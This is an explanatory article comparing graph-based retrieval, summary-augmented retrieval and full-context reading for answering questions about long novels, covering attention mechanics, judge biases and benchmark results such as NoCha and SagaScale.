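The most important control was map-reduce summarising without a graph. It produced about as many claims as GraphRAG, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. The judge slightly preferred GraphRAG's answers at some levels, with comprehensiveness win rates of 57% on the podcasts and 64% on the news. GraphRAG's advantage over vector retrieval therefore seems to come mostly from covering all of the text rather than from the graph.

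The graph does reduce how much text the model has to read when someone asks many questions about a whole collection. The top-level reports on the podcasts come to less than 3% of the source text, and answers based on them contain just as many claims. But the experiment didn't test answers based on summaries of the text in its original order, so ordinary chapter summaries might have reduced the reading just as much.

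The claim counts also don't distinguish invented claims from true ones. Edge and colleagues suggest comparing how often each method produces invented claims, but they did not do so.

The experiment compared ways of handling a text too long for a model to read at once. Neither collection would have fitted into GPT-4 Turbo's window of 128,000 tokens, and the experiment did not test full-text reading. Almost any novel, by contrast, now fits into the window of a leading model.

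### Waiting for the question

GraphRAG answers every question from the same general reports. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReTAG* that such reports may omit details a particular question needs. Their system finds the main topics of a collection and builds a separate graph and set of reports for each. To answer a question, it chooses the matching topic and retrieves only the most relevant reports. On the same two collections, they report better answers and shorter waiting times than with their own reimplementation of GraphRAG.

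Microsoft's *LazyGraphRAG* postpones all use of a language model until someone asks a question. To prepare the text, simple language software picks out noun phrases and records which ones occur together. The system divides the resulting graph of concepts into communities but doesn't summarise them. Preparation costs the same as for vector retrieval and 0.1% as much as for GraphRAG.

A language model first splits the question into three to five narrower ones. For each of these, the system ranks the chunks by similarity, then ranks the communities by their highest-ranked chunks. A cheap language model checks chunks from the top communities for relevance, searching further in communities where it finds relevant chunks. It stops when it runs out of promising communities or reaches a set number of checks. A model then extracts claims from the relevant chunks, and the system keeps the best ones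 for the final answer. Like vector retrieval, this method goes straight to likely passages, but it also tries to search more than one part of the collection.

Microsoft tested LazyGraphRAG on 5,590 news articles with 100 generated questions and an LLM judge. With 100 relevance checks, it matched GraphRAG's global search on global questions at less than 1/700 of the cost per question. With 500 checks, it beat every other method on both local and global questions, at 4% of the cost of global search.

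The BenchmarkQED tests of June 2025 were broader, with 200 questions, six trials for each and GPT-4.1 as the judge. Microsoft reports that LazyGraphRAG won all 96 comparisons with other methods, including RAPTOR and three forms of GraphRAG search, and that all but one of the wins were statistically significant. The other methods did relatively better on the types of question they were designed for, such as global questions for GraphRAG's global search and local ones for vector retrieval.

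LazyGraphRAG also kept its lead when vector retrieval had a million-token window, the closest any of these experiments comes to full-text reading. It led on every quality and every type of question, and the lead was significant except for the relevance of answers to one type of local question. So a large window did not make up for the lack of a step that selects and organises the evidence.

The result is weaker evidence of how well a long-context model would read a novel. The window contained retrieved pieces of many separate news articles, not a continuous text in which the order of events matters. GPT-4.1 is also several generations old, and the judge did not check whether the answers were correct.

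### Judges that prefer the first answer, and the longer one

The evidence for graphs so far comes mainly from LLM judges, which are easily biased. In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025), Zeng, Luo and colleagues ran LightRAG, another graph-based system, twice on the same questions and had an LLM judge compare the two sets of answers. An unbiased judge would have rated the sets about equal, but GPT-4o mini gave a 90% win rate to the set whose answers were longer and always shown first. Four other models also favoured that set.

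Zeng and colleagues then looked at the causes separately:

- **Position.** Judges favoured the answer they saw first. Swapping the order could change the win rates by more than 30 points.
- **Length.** With the effect of position removed, an extra 25 tokens on answers of about 200 tokens could open a gap of more than 50 points.
- **Trial.** In five runs of one comparison with the same questions, each of the two systems won twice and one run was a tie.

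To correct for bias in earlier comparisons, researchers had each pair of answers judged in both orders, rewrote the shorter answer to match the length of the longer one, and repeated the comparison 25 times. LightRAG's win rate over plain vector retrieval on a set of agriculture textbooks fell from the published 67% to 39%. Part of the drop came from allowing ties, but plain retrieval also won more often than LightRAG. Microsoft's GraphRAG still did better than plain retrieval overall, by a modest margin.

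Edge and colleagues' five repetitions reduce the effect of chance, and counting claims avoids any effect from the order of the answers. Neither corrects for length, because a longer answer usually contains more claims. BenchmarkQED alternates the order of the answers and repeats each comparison, but these steps don't correct for length either. In the one example that Microsoft prints in full, LazyGraphRAG's answer about choosing health insurance is much longer than vector retrieval's. It also contains more useful detail, and a win rate can't show whether the judge rewarded the length or the detail.

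Generated questions can also be a problem. Zeng and colleagues used a common method to generate questions about the first *Harry Potter* novel, and one was about how to predict box office success. More than half focused on minor characters from the opening, such as Mr Dursley. The method had summarised only the beginnings and ends of texts. Zeng and colleagues' own questions start from particular entities, relationships or groups of these in a graph, so they are easier to answer from the book. But many are close to local questions, which may help explain why graphs gained so little.

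In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, used as a judge, sometimes reversed its verdict when the order of two summaries changed. This order bias was smaller with GPT-5.4 but still present.

### Scores against reference answers

Researchers also test these systems by comparing their answers with an answer key. In *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced GraphRAG-Bench, a set of questions about medical guidelines and pre-20th-century novels. Han and colleagues used existing tests, including NovelQA, a set of questions about novels. In *WildGraphBench* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues built their collection from the web pages that Wikipedia articles cite and used statements from those articles as the answer key.

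| Test | Vector retrieval | Microsoft's GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG-Bench novels: single facts | 60.9% | 49.3% |
| GraphRAG-Bench novels: reasoning | 42.9% | 50.9% |
| GraphRAG-Bench novels: summarising | 51.3% | 64.4% |
| NovelQA | 57.1% | 39.2% (global), 53.0% (local) |
| WildGraphBench: single facts | 66.9% | 56.5% (global) |
| WildGraphBench: several facts | 35.1% | 47.6% (global) |
| WildGraphBench: section summaries (F1) | 15.8% | 13.8% (global) |

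Vector retrieval is usually better at finding a single fact, and GraphRAG is usually better when an answer has to connect several. This fits the distinction between local and whole-document questions, but the results for summaries conflict.

On the novels, GraphRAG's summaries were more accurate than vector retrieval's but covered less of the relevant evidence (76% against 84%). On the medical guidelines, they were far less accurate (42% against 66%). The summarising questions are also narrower than their name suggests. One is about the role a Cornish boatman plays for visitors to the region, rather than the novel as a whole.

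In WildGraphBench, the systems had to reproduce the facts in a section of a Wikipedia article, and all of them did badly. They were scored by F1, which combines the share of the section's facts that appear in the answer with the share of the answer's facts that appear in the section. On articles about people, the best system scored 8.0% and human participants only 15.3%. Wikipedia's editors chose which facts to include in the section, so a good summary with different facts would also score badly. Wang and colleagues suggest that vector retrieval did best because it supplied a wider variety of original text, while the graph systems lost details when building and condensing their graphs.

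Han and colleagues also compared summaries with ones written by people, and GraphRAG's global search did worst or nearly worst on all four datasets. Most of the questions were about particular roles or events, where details matter. As they describe it, global search picked the reports most similar to the question, so it lacked the full coverage that led to better results in Edge and colleagues' experiment. Han and colleagues' main measure was word overlap, which can be misleading. When Sumit and colleagues compared pairs of good reference answers to the same questions, the overlap was only 0.20, hardly more than the 0.16 between LadderRAG's answers and the references.

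More worryingly, in one of Han and colleagues' tests, global search correctly handled only 19% of questions that the text can't answer, while vector retrieval handled 96%. A reader who asks global search why a character did something that never happens in the book could easily get a confident explanation.

*PAGE-RAG* (2026) notes that graphs extracted automatically from long texts can also be noisy or incomplete. For one set of questions, Han and colleagues found that only about 66% of the entities in the right answers appeared in the graph. All three studies built their graphs mainly with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Using the larger GPT-4o raised GraphRAG's accuracy on one test from 71% to 75%, so current models would probably do better still.

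High token use is harder to fix. In GraphRAG-Bench, vector retrieval used an average of 879 tokens per question about the novels, while GraphRAG's global search used 331,375. That is more than the full text of *Moby-Dick*, although the collection contains several novels. HippoRAG 2, which uses a graph only to find original passages, used about 1,000 tokens. It came close to vector retrieval on single facts and to GraphRAG on summarising, which makes it the best all-round system in that test.

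### Summaries and passages together

If coverage matters more than the graph, a plain summary might provide much of the benefit. In *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o summarise each chunk of a book and then condense those summaries into one. They tested ways of using the final summary on five sets of questions about long stories, with Qwen2.5-72B writing all the answers.

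The summary alone gave an average score of 55.6, and vector retrieval alone gave 59.5. RAPTOR scored 58.4 and HippoRAG 2 scored 61.4. Adding the summary to the passages from vector retrieval raised the score to 64.7, higher than either RAPTOR's tree or HippoRAG 2's graph. Li and colleagues also trained an embedding model to use the summary when searching, which raised the score to 67.9. These questions have definite answers, so the summary apparently helps a model understand passages even when the question isn't about the whole book.

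LadderRAG follows the same approach with more levels. Sumit and colleagues keep passages, summaries of chapters and of groups of chapters, and five book-level *cards* in one index. The cards cover the book's structure, characters, terms, chronology and recurring themes, and the structure card has a line about every chapter. Preparing a book with GPT-5 mini cost 41 cents on average.

Sumit and colleagues redesigned the system four times after the first version made errors such as mistaking a cab driver's cough for Ginger's. They tested every version on the same 80 questions about *Black Beauty* and used an LLM judge to flag answers whose main point was wrong.

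| Version | Main change | Location recall | Flagged answers | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | One search per question | 0.34 | 35% | $0.0029 |
| v2 | Up to three searches, and at most two passages per chapter | 0.52 | 22% | $0.0033 |
| v3 | A separate check that can reject passages | 0.69 | 40% | $0.0161 |
| v4 | Searches for the question's exact words, but no cards or summaries when answering | 0.72 | 30% | $0.0050 |
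| v4b | v4 with the cards and summaries restored | 0.71 | 21% | $0.0053 |

Versions 3 and 4 found more of the right chapters than version 2 but gave worse answers. In version 3, the new check often threw out correct evidence because the book's wording differed from the question's. For example, it looked for a "third sort" of man, a phrase the book doesn't use. About half of the flagged answers said something was "not found".

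Version 4 dropped the check, but the model no longer had the cards and summaries when it wrote its answer. It failed on questions about why the book is arranged as it is, and it confused speakers. Version 4b restored the cards and summaries, which reduced the errors again, but only to the level of version 2. The judge's count could change by about two questions when it regraded identical answers, so versions 2 and 4b are effectively tied. The extra passages that version 4b found made little difference to the number of wrong answers on this book.

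Sumit and colleagues also ran v4b on 178 questions from the other 13 books that the first version had got wrong. Location recall rose from 0.36 to 0.79. Human readers gave these answers, together with the answers to 13 questions about *Black Beauty*, an average of 6.5 out of 10. Some readers were much stricter than others. A panel from a university English department gave an average of 4.7, while the two most lenient readers averaged 7.7. Answers based on all the necessary chapters scored 6.9 and the others 6.0, so finding the right passages helps but isn't enough. In one case, the system retrieved both chapters it needed from *Persuasion* but explained the wrong event.

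There are no human ratings of the first version's answers to the same questions, and Sumit and colleagues did not compare LadderRAG with GraphRAG or full-text reading. They put the cost of these v4b answers at $0.0066 each. At current prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, a much stronger model, putting all of *Black Beauty* into its context window would cost about 64 cents for the first question and 3 cents for each later one.

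## How a long-context model reads a book, and where its reading weakens

When all of *Black Beauty* is in a model's context window, so are the three chapters with Ginger's cough. Whether the model connects those chapters depends on *attention*, the calculation that carries information from one part of a text to another. Attention can link any two passages in a book, but it takes a lot of computation, and the links tend to weaken as the text gets longer.

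### Queries, keys and values

Almost all large language models are *transformers*. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. At first, the list for the word "he" represents little more than the word itself. Each layer adds information from other tokens, so in later layers the list may also represent who "he" is and what he has just done.

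To do this, a layer computes three shorter lists for every token, called the *query*, the *key* and the *value*. Roughly, the query represents the kind of information relevant to the token, the key represents the kind of information the token can supply, and the value is the information it passes on. In the scene with the musket, the query for "he" should match the key for "Starbuck", so that the value for "Starbuck" goes into the list for "he". The model learns these roles in training.

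Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, write the calculation in three steps. The first gives each token t a score:

s_t = (q · k_t) / √d

Here q is the current token's query, k_t is the key of token t, and d is the number of entries in each. The top of the fraction is the same multiplying and adding as in vector retrieval. Next, a function called *softmax* turns the scores into weights:

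α_t = exp(s_t) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_n))

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The last step uses the weights to average the values:

u = α₁v₁ + … + α_n v_n

Each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, one per *head*, and each head has its own queries, keys and values. The small model that Gollapudi and colleagues studied has 28 layers with 16 heads each.

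When a model writes text, each token can use only itself and the tokens before it, so a question placed after the book can draw on every page. Vector retrieval compares the question with each chunk once, but attention compares every token with every earlier one, then repeats this in the next layer with the updated lists. By the time the model reaches the question, the tokens describing Ginger's cough at the cab stand may already carry information from her two earlier coughs, which couldn't happen if each cough were in a separately processed chunk.

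### Thirty-nine billion comparisons

In each head of each layer, a text of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, because each token is compared with itself and every token before it. A ten-page story of 4,000 tokens needs about 8 million. *Moby-Dick* is 70 times as long and needs about 39 billion, 4,900 times as many. The computation for attention therefore grows with the square of the length. Most of the other computation in a transformer grows only in proportion to the length, so attention takes up a larger share of the total as texts get longer.

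The model stores the book's keys and values in a *KV cache*. To write the next word of an answer, it needs only that word's query, which it compares with the stored keys. Without the cache, it would have to process the whole book again for every word. The model can also reuse the cache for later questions about the book, which is why providers charge less for those questions. But the cache takes up roughly a thousand times as much memory as an index of embeddings for the same text, according to Gollapudi and colleagues.

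### Leaving most of the comparisons out

*Sparse attention* reduces computation by applying the full calculation to only some of the earlier tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced its version in September 2025, and most major developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have since adopted something similar. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Ding, 2026) lists Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro among the models that use sparse attention.

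In DeepSeek's design, a small component called an indexer scores all the earlier tokens, and the model attends only to the k highest-scoring ones, for example 2,048 out of 128,000. The number of pairs to score still grows with the square of the length, but scoring each pair takes much less computation than full attention. The method reportedly cut the cost of training and running the model on long texts by more than half, with similar test results.

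Like vector retrieval, sparse attention picks the top k items by score, so it could miss passages for the same reason. But it makes a new selection for each token, usually in each layer, so information that one token misses may still reach it through another. With k at 2,048, a token could receive information from about 4 million others through two layers, more than a million-token window holds.

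Ding proves that this reach isn't always enough. The proof uses a task in which a model must combine information from all over the input to work out a location, then look up what is stored there. A reader does something similar when they work out from scattered hints who committed a murder, then go back to the scene that gives the murderer away. A full-attention model with two layers can do Ding's task perfectly, but a two-layer sparse model does hardly better than a coin toss if k is small compared with the length of the input.

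The result is limited evidence about actual models, because Ding also shows that a sparse model with L layers can do the task perfectly once k^(L−1) is at least about the length of the input. With k at 2,048, three layers are enough for 4 million tokens, and large models have dozens. Ding suggests that sparse attention helps explain why open-weight models have fallen further behind closed ones in 2026, but the developers also differ in computing power and training methods.

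Sparse attention loses little accuracy on average. *DisSparse* (2026) reports that several sparse methods stayed within 0.8 points of full attention in retrieval tests, but warns that such methods can drop a rare but critical token. In *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026), a small Qwen model did nearly as well with sparse as with full attention at 512,000 tokens on RULER, a set of 13 artificial tasks. The largest losses, from 256,000 tokens on, were on tasks that require finding one fact among many similar ones. These losses matter for surprising findings because a detail like Bulkington's disappearance depends on a few lines that resemble many others.

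*Hybrid* models combine different kinds of layer. In the Qwen3.5 family, some layers use full attention, while others keep a summary of the text that they update with each token. The summary stays the same size, so the computation in these layers grows only in proportion to the text's length, but details can be lost because space is limited. The full-attention layers can still look up the original tokens.

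Subquadratic says its SubQ Savant model avoids the growth in computation with sparse attention alone, because the work of choosing which tokens to attend to also grows only in proportion to the length of the text. By the company's figures, each attention layer needs 1/23 of the computation of full attention at 128,000 tokens and 1/575 at 4 million.

### Lost in the middle

The best-known weakness of long-context models, called "lost in the middle", has shrunk a great deal. A 2023 study gave models a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied that document's position. The models did best when it came first or last, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when it was in the middle.

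Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with eight newer models. They used 20 documents per question and tested the one containing the answer in five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the smallest model, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. The gap was larger in some other languages, such as Arabic, where it was 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4. Letting a model reason before answering made its results more even across positions. Most models still did slightly worse when the answer was in the middle. The 20 documents together are also much shorter than a novel.

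The effect may come from the design of transformers, since *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) reports that it is present before training. The earliest tokens can influence the end of a text by many routes, because every later token can pass on their information, and the last tokens have a direct route. Tokens in the middle have neither advantage. The paper also finds that the dip gets relatively deeper in the first 100 steps of training. But the small gaps in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 suggest that full training can overcome most of it.

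Where information sits in the text still matters more in harder tasks. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, hid a school maths problem in up to 64,000 tokens of other text. When that text was made up of solved maths problems, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end and 8% of those in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, lost only 32 points in the middle, and three other newer models lost at most 4. When the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four newer models did much worse, losing between 16 and 56 points.

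This probably exaggerates the danger for someone asking about a book, because Zhang and colleagues moved the task itself to the middle. The models often seem to have solved the wrong problem. Among the first five models tested, 76% of wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to a neighbouring problem. When the researchers repeated the problem at the end of an 8,000-token text, all nine models came within 4 points of their normal score. A reader can get the same benefit by putting the question after the book.

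There is some evidence of position effects in novels too. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) tested models on whole novels and found that a passage's position affected how well they understood it.

### Dilution among similar passages

Attention weights have to add up to 1, so every additional token takes some weight from the others. Suppose one token holds the answer and has a score 8 points higher than all the rest. In a text of 1,000 tokens, it gets about 75% of the weight. With the same lead in a text as long as *Moby-Dick*, it gets about 1%.

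Gollapudi and colleagues measured the effect with collections of short web passages. For each query, the model had to name the passage that answered it best, and many of the other passages closely resembled the right one. The first choice of Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right for 95.0% of queries with 500 passages (about 45,000 tokens), but for 16.2% with 10,000 passages (about a million tokens).

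Most of the study examines a small model that the researchers trained for this task, so that they could measure its attention directly. For a layer near the point where the model's answer becomes fixed, they calculated how much of the attention output came from the right passage.

| Passages | Small model: right first choices | Share of attention output from the right passage | Vector retrieval: right first choices |
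|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 91% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 74% | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 19% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 6% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 20.2% |

The total size of the layer's output fell by only about a third, so later layers still received plenty of information, but nearly all of it came from the wrong passages. With 2,500 passages, at least one head still ranked the right passage first for about half of the queries, but the output of the other heads outweighed it.

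Together, two changes raised the small model's accuracy with 10,000 passages from 0.2% to about 20%, matching vector retrieval. The first multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of passages, which widens the gap between the best score and the rest. The second uses a middle layer to pick 256 passages and excludes the others from later layers.

Sparse attention works much like that second change, so it may sometimes reduce dilution. *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) compared full and sparse attention in a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. The sparse version scored up to 5 points lower on texts of up to a million tokens. At 10 million tokens, it scored 63.9 on RULER, 4 points higher than full attention. It also led by about 9 points on PaperTrail, a test of finding and connecting facts across scientific papers, but scored only 29.1.

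The fall from 95.0% to 16.2% is partly due to the difficulty of the collection, since vector retrieval fell almost as far. Gemini 3 Flash is also older than the Gemini 4 models. A novel differs from a collection of 10,000 unrelated passages, but it returns to the same few people and places, so a model has to distinguish the musket scene from every other scene between Starbuck and Ahab.

### Finding a fact without using it

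A model may be able to quote a passage and still give it no weight in a judgment. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, tested this with company reports. They wrote a paragraph about a specific financial risk for each of 12 US companies, such as a large legal settlement, and inserted it into a short version of the company's annual report. They then asked models for an investment judgment. To measure the paragraph's influence, they compared the result with the average for five versions that had neutral text in its place:

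influence = judgment with the risk paragraph − average judgment with neutral text

In one experiment, researchers lengthened a text about a company from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens by adding unrelated accounting and legal prose. The models learned nothing new about the company, so their judgment should not have changed. In separate runs, the researchers asked the models directly about the risk.

| Length in tokens | Qwen3.5 9B: rise in probability of "sell" | Qwen3.5 9B: risks found when asked | Qwen3.8 Max: rise in estimated default risk |
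|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.2 points | 12 of 12 | 6.06 points |
| 8,000 | 0.5 points | 12 of 12 | 3.79 points |
| 32,000 | 0.1 points | 12 of 12 | 4.59 points |
| 128,000 | 0.4 points | 12 of 12 | 3.15 points |

By 32,000 tokens, the risk affected the smaller model's judgment no more than an irrelevant paragraph did, yet the model could still state the details for all 12 companies. When Liu and Liu varied the severity of the risk at 128,000 tokens, the model still ranked pairs of risks correctly 79% of the time, down from 93% in the short text. But the difference in its judgment between the mildest and the most severe risk had shrunk to less than a fifth of its size in the short text.

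Stronger models did better. A Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters still showed an effect at full length, though it fell from 10.5 points to 3.4. The decline for Qwen3.8 Max, a commercial model, was not statistically significant. Liu and Liu also removed real risk disclosures from 20 complete annual reports. Removing them did not change the 27-billion-parameter model's judgment, although it could find all 20 disclosures when asked. Removing them from short excerpts did seem to change its judgment, but the evidence was weaker.

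Liu and Liu found that the risk paragraph had less influence when they lengthened the text, even though they kept its distance from the question the same. Moving the paragraph further from the question while keeping the text at 8,000 tokens didn't change its influence, so this problem is different from being lost in the middle.

Because Qwen3.5 is a hybrid, the paragraph can affect the judgment through the running summary or through lookup in the full-attention layers. Liu and Liu replaced the running summary with one from a report without the risk, which removed about two thirds of the paragraph's influence even though the model could still look up the original text. Blocking lookup had an effect of similar size. The model represented the paragraph internally as clearly in long texts as in short ones, so the weakness seems to lie in carrying the information to the point where the model makes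 its judgment.

More reasoning did not restore the paragraph's influence, and repeating the paragraph word for word near the question had little effect. Summarising the report in pieces removed the influence at every length, because the notes left the risk out. Adding a short, structured statement of the relevant facts just before the judgment, with the full report still in the window, did restore it. At 128,000 tokens, this raised the influence to 8.5 points, well above the 3.2 points in the short report, so the restatement may have given the risk too much weight.

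The study is about finance, but describing how a novel treats loyalty also requires a judgment based on many passages. A model might describe the musket scene correctly when asked about it, yet barely take it into account when writing about loyalty. If the study's remedy also works for novels, the model should list the scenes that bear on loyalty before judging what they show together. The list would have to be well chosen, because it could also lead the model to give too much weight to whatever it includes.

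### Losing the shape of a story

Some facts about a novel depend on its whole structure, such as how much time passes between the first chapter and the last. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven leading models could work this out, summarise the plot and describe how the novel's world is arranged. None kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, which is about 160 pages, or less than a quarter of *Moby-Dick*.

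Elapsed time is a good test because a model has to add it up. A novel might use "the next morning" in one chapter and "that winter" in another, go back ten years in a third, and never give a total. A model could find all these phrases and still get the answer wrong by missing that one chapter is a flashback. Hamilton and colleagues published their results in March 2026, so the models they tested are older than today's leading ones. Their main point is that developers need to look beyond tests for the "lost in the middle" problem, and they are right, since a model can do well on those tests without following a plot.

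### True and false claims about new novels

The most careful early test of how well models understand whole novels is NoCha, from *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024). It has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, all but four published in 2023 or 2024. Readers of the books wrote the claims, and each pair contains a true claim and a slightly altered false version of it.

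One pair of true and false claims on NoCha's website is about Robert Jackson Bennett's *The Tainted Cup*. In the true claim, a character called Nusis can't work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, despite her skills, while in the false claim she can. The key is a disguised cure for a poison, so there is no portal to identify. To judge the claims with confidence, a model has to connect Nusis's failure with what the book reveals about the key.

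The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and it gets credit for a pair of claims only if it labels both correctly. Each pair has one true claim and one false one, so always answering "true" would label half of the claims correctly but earn no credit. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right.

| Model | True claims right | False claims right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
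| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 75.9% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.2% | 64.7% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.7% | 83.7% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3% | 83.5% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2% | 78.8% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51.7% | 78.1% | 34.2% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 69% of single claims right, but it often rejected both versions of the same event. All five open-weight models scored below 25%. The models didn't all attempt the same pairs, because some books were too long for some models and the Gemini models refused others.

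To get a human baseline, Karpinska and colleagues hired new readers of six of the books to check 152 claims. The readers agreed with the original labels on 148, or 97.4%. That figure counts single claims, so it isn't directly comparable with the models' pair scores. If the claims formed 76 complete pairs, the readers got 95–97% of the pairs right, far above GPT-4o's score.

The models were least accurate on claims that depend on the whole book. In a sample of 121 pairs, 48% needed evidence from across the book, 40% needed one longer passage and 12% needed only a sentence or two. The six commercial models scored 41.6% on the whole-book pairs, 47.6% on the passage pairs and 59.8% on the sentence pairs. They also scored lower on fantasy and science fiction (38.8%) than on historical fiction (56.4%), perhaps because general knowledge helps less in an invented world.

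Four of the books are short-story collections, so Karpinska and colleagues could vary only the amount of irrelevant text. They gave the models either the one relevant story or the entire collection of about 129,000 tokens. Claude 3 Opus's accuracy was up to 44.5 points lower with the entire collection. The Gemini models' accuracy hardly changed, so extra text can affect models of the same generation very differently.

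The models sometimes gave the correct answer but a wrong reason for it. For books they knew, the researchers found errors in 17% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations for correct answers and 66% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. One model quoted a sentence that doesn't appear in the book. Anyone using a model to study a novel should therefore check the passages it cites as well as its conclusion.

These scores are two years old. *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models* reports that NoCha gained 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024. Testing the newest models on the original pairs would be less informative than in 2024, because reviews and summaries of those novels have had time to get into training data. Keeping most of the claims private helps keep the answers out of training data, but not the books, so a fair comparison with today's models would need new novels.

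### Why needles say little about comprehension

For years, the standard test of a long context window was to hide one sentence in a long text and ask about it. In Iyyer's example, from *How can long-context language models improve RAG?*, the hidden sentence says that the secret ingredient in a sandwich is Vegemite, and the model has to name the ingredient. By 2024, the best models could answer such "needle in a haystack" questions almost every time.

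This is the easiest kind of local question, because one sentence contains the whole answer, the question repeats that sentence's words, and a line about Vegemite stands out in almost any book. Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus sometimes remarked that the sentence seemed out of place. The task doesn't require a model to combine passages, follow the order of events or work out what a character is hiding.

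GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on the basic needle test with 128,000 tokens but only 40.2% on NoCha. Command R, an open-weight model, scored 98% on the needle test, but its best NoCha result, 22.5%, was worse than guessing. Even the NoCha claims that depend on only a sentence or two were much harder for models than the needle test, perhaps because the evidence is part of the story. A model that fails the needle test will probably fail with a novel too, but passing the test shows only that the model can find a conspicuous sentence.

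### What the scores of late 2026 cover

Newer tests are harder, but many still mostly test retrieval. RULER adds tasks such as finding several needles and counting common words. In OpenAI's MRCR, a long conversation contains several near-identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the response to one of them, such as the second poem about tapirs.

*HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) combines MRCR with two question-answering tasks from RULER and two tasks about novels. Mai and Attia tested ten models with context windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens. They left out texts of more than about 128,000 words, which would rule out *Moby-Dick*, to stay within the models' input limits. They scored the plot summaries mainly by word overlap with a reference summary, which is an unreliable measure.

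Fiction.liveBench tests understanding more directly. Epoch AI describes it as 36 questions about 30 stories from a website for amateur writers. To answer them, a model has to track the order of events and what each character knows or wants, and infer what the story only implies.

Subquadratic published scores for SubQ Savant on December 2, 2026. By its own account, the model scores 92.6% on RULER at 4 million tokens. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning across several documents, the company gives these figures:

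| Model | AA-LCR score reported by Subquadratic |
|---|---|
| SubQ Savant | 84.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 82.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.8% |
| Gemini Hydrogen | 72.3% |

The first four are within three points of each other, and the comparison leaves out the strongest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Subquadratic gives no RULER scores for its rivals. SubQ Savant scores 68% on LongBench V2, which covers texts from 8,000 to 2 million tokens, so its understanding is weaker than its RULER result suggests. None of these figures measures how well it would follow a theme through a novel.

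Many developers no longer give long-context tests much prominence. Zhang and colleagues looked for seven families of these tests, including RULER, in the main results tables for four flagship models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1). They found none, though all four developers reported scores for coding and for agent tasks such as browsing the web.

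## Full text, single-pass retrieval and agentic retrieval tested on the same novels

For SagaScale, Du and colleagues gave the same questions about the same 103 novels to models that used vector retrieval, agentic retrieval or the full text. Full text scored highest on average for books that fitted into the context window, though not for every model. At least for questions with short answers, this is a fairer comparison than setting scores from NoCha, which tests models on whole novels, against scores from CrossChapterQA, which tests retrieval. Those two benchmarks use different books, questions and grading, so we can't tell from their scores which method is better.

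### Questions made from Wikipedia summaries

Du and colleagues criticise LaRA, a 2025 test that also compared retrieval with full text, because a model that writes questions from a single passage tends to produce local questions. They add that over 75% of the questions in one of LaRA's book tasks start with "why". For SagaScale, they gave the question-writing model plot and character summaries that the tested models would not get. These came from each novel's Wikipedia page, or from the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike for the 26 Chinese novels.

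A language model first discarded sections with criticism, adaptations or other outside material. It split the rest into short statements and used each one to retrieve three chunks of the novel. DeepSeek-R1 then received the summary and the chunks, and wrote questions that draw on several passages but can be answered with a number, a name or a short phrase. One asks why the defence in Wilkie Collins's *The Law and the Lady* could not prove that Sara Macallan meant to obtain arsenic.

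Of the 11,584 questions, 1,124 passed the filters. GPT-4o searched the web and kept questions whose answers it could confirm. Du and colleagues used a count of Google results to remove obscure questions, such as which direction travellers take between two valleys in William Morris's *The Roots of the Mountains*. The contamination filter removed the most questions. It dropped any that GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer without the book.

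The filter should have removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer from memory, but the model later answered 10.4% of the remaining questions that way. The highest score from memory was 11.7%, by OpenAI's o1, so memory probably explains little of the results. Du and colleagues checked a sample of 100 questions by hand and found that 95 were fully correct.

### Full text wins when the book fits

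Vector retrieval supplied three 512-token chunks. Agentic retrieval allowed up to eight searches of three chunks each, for a maximum of 24 chunks, or about 5% of a 250,000-token novel. GPT-4o graded the responses against the answer key and agreed closely with human grading on a sample of 100.

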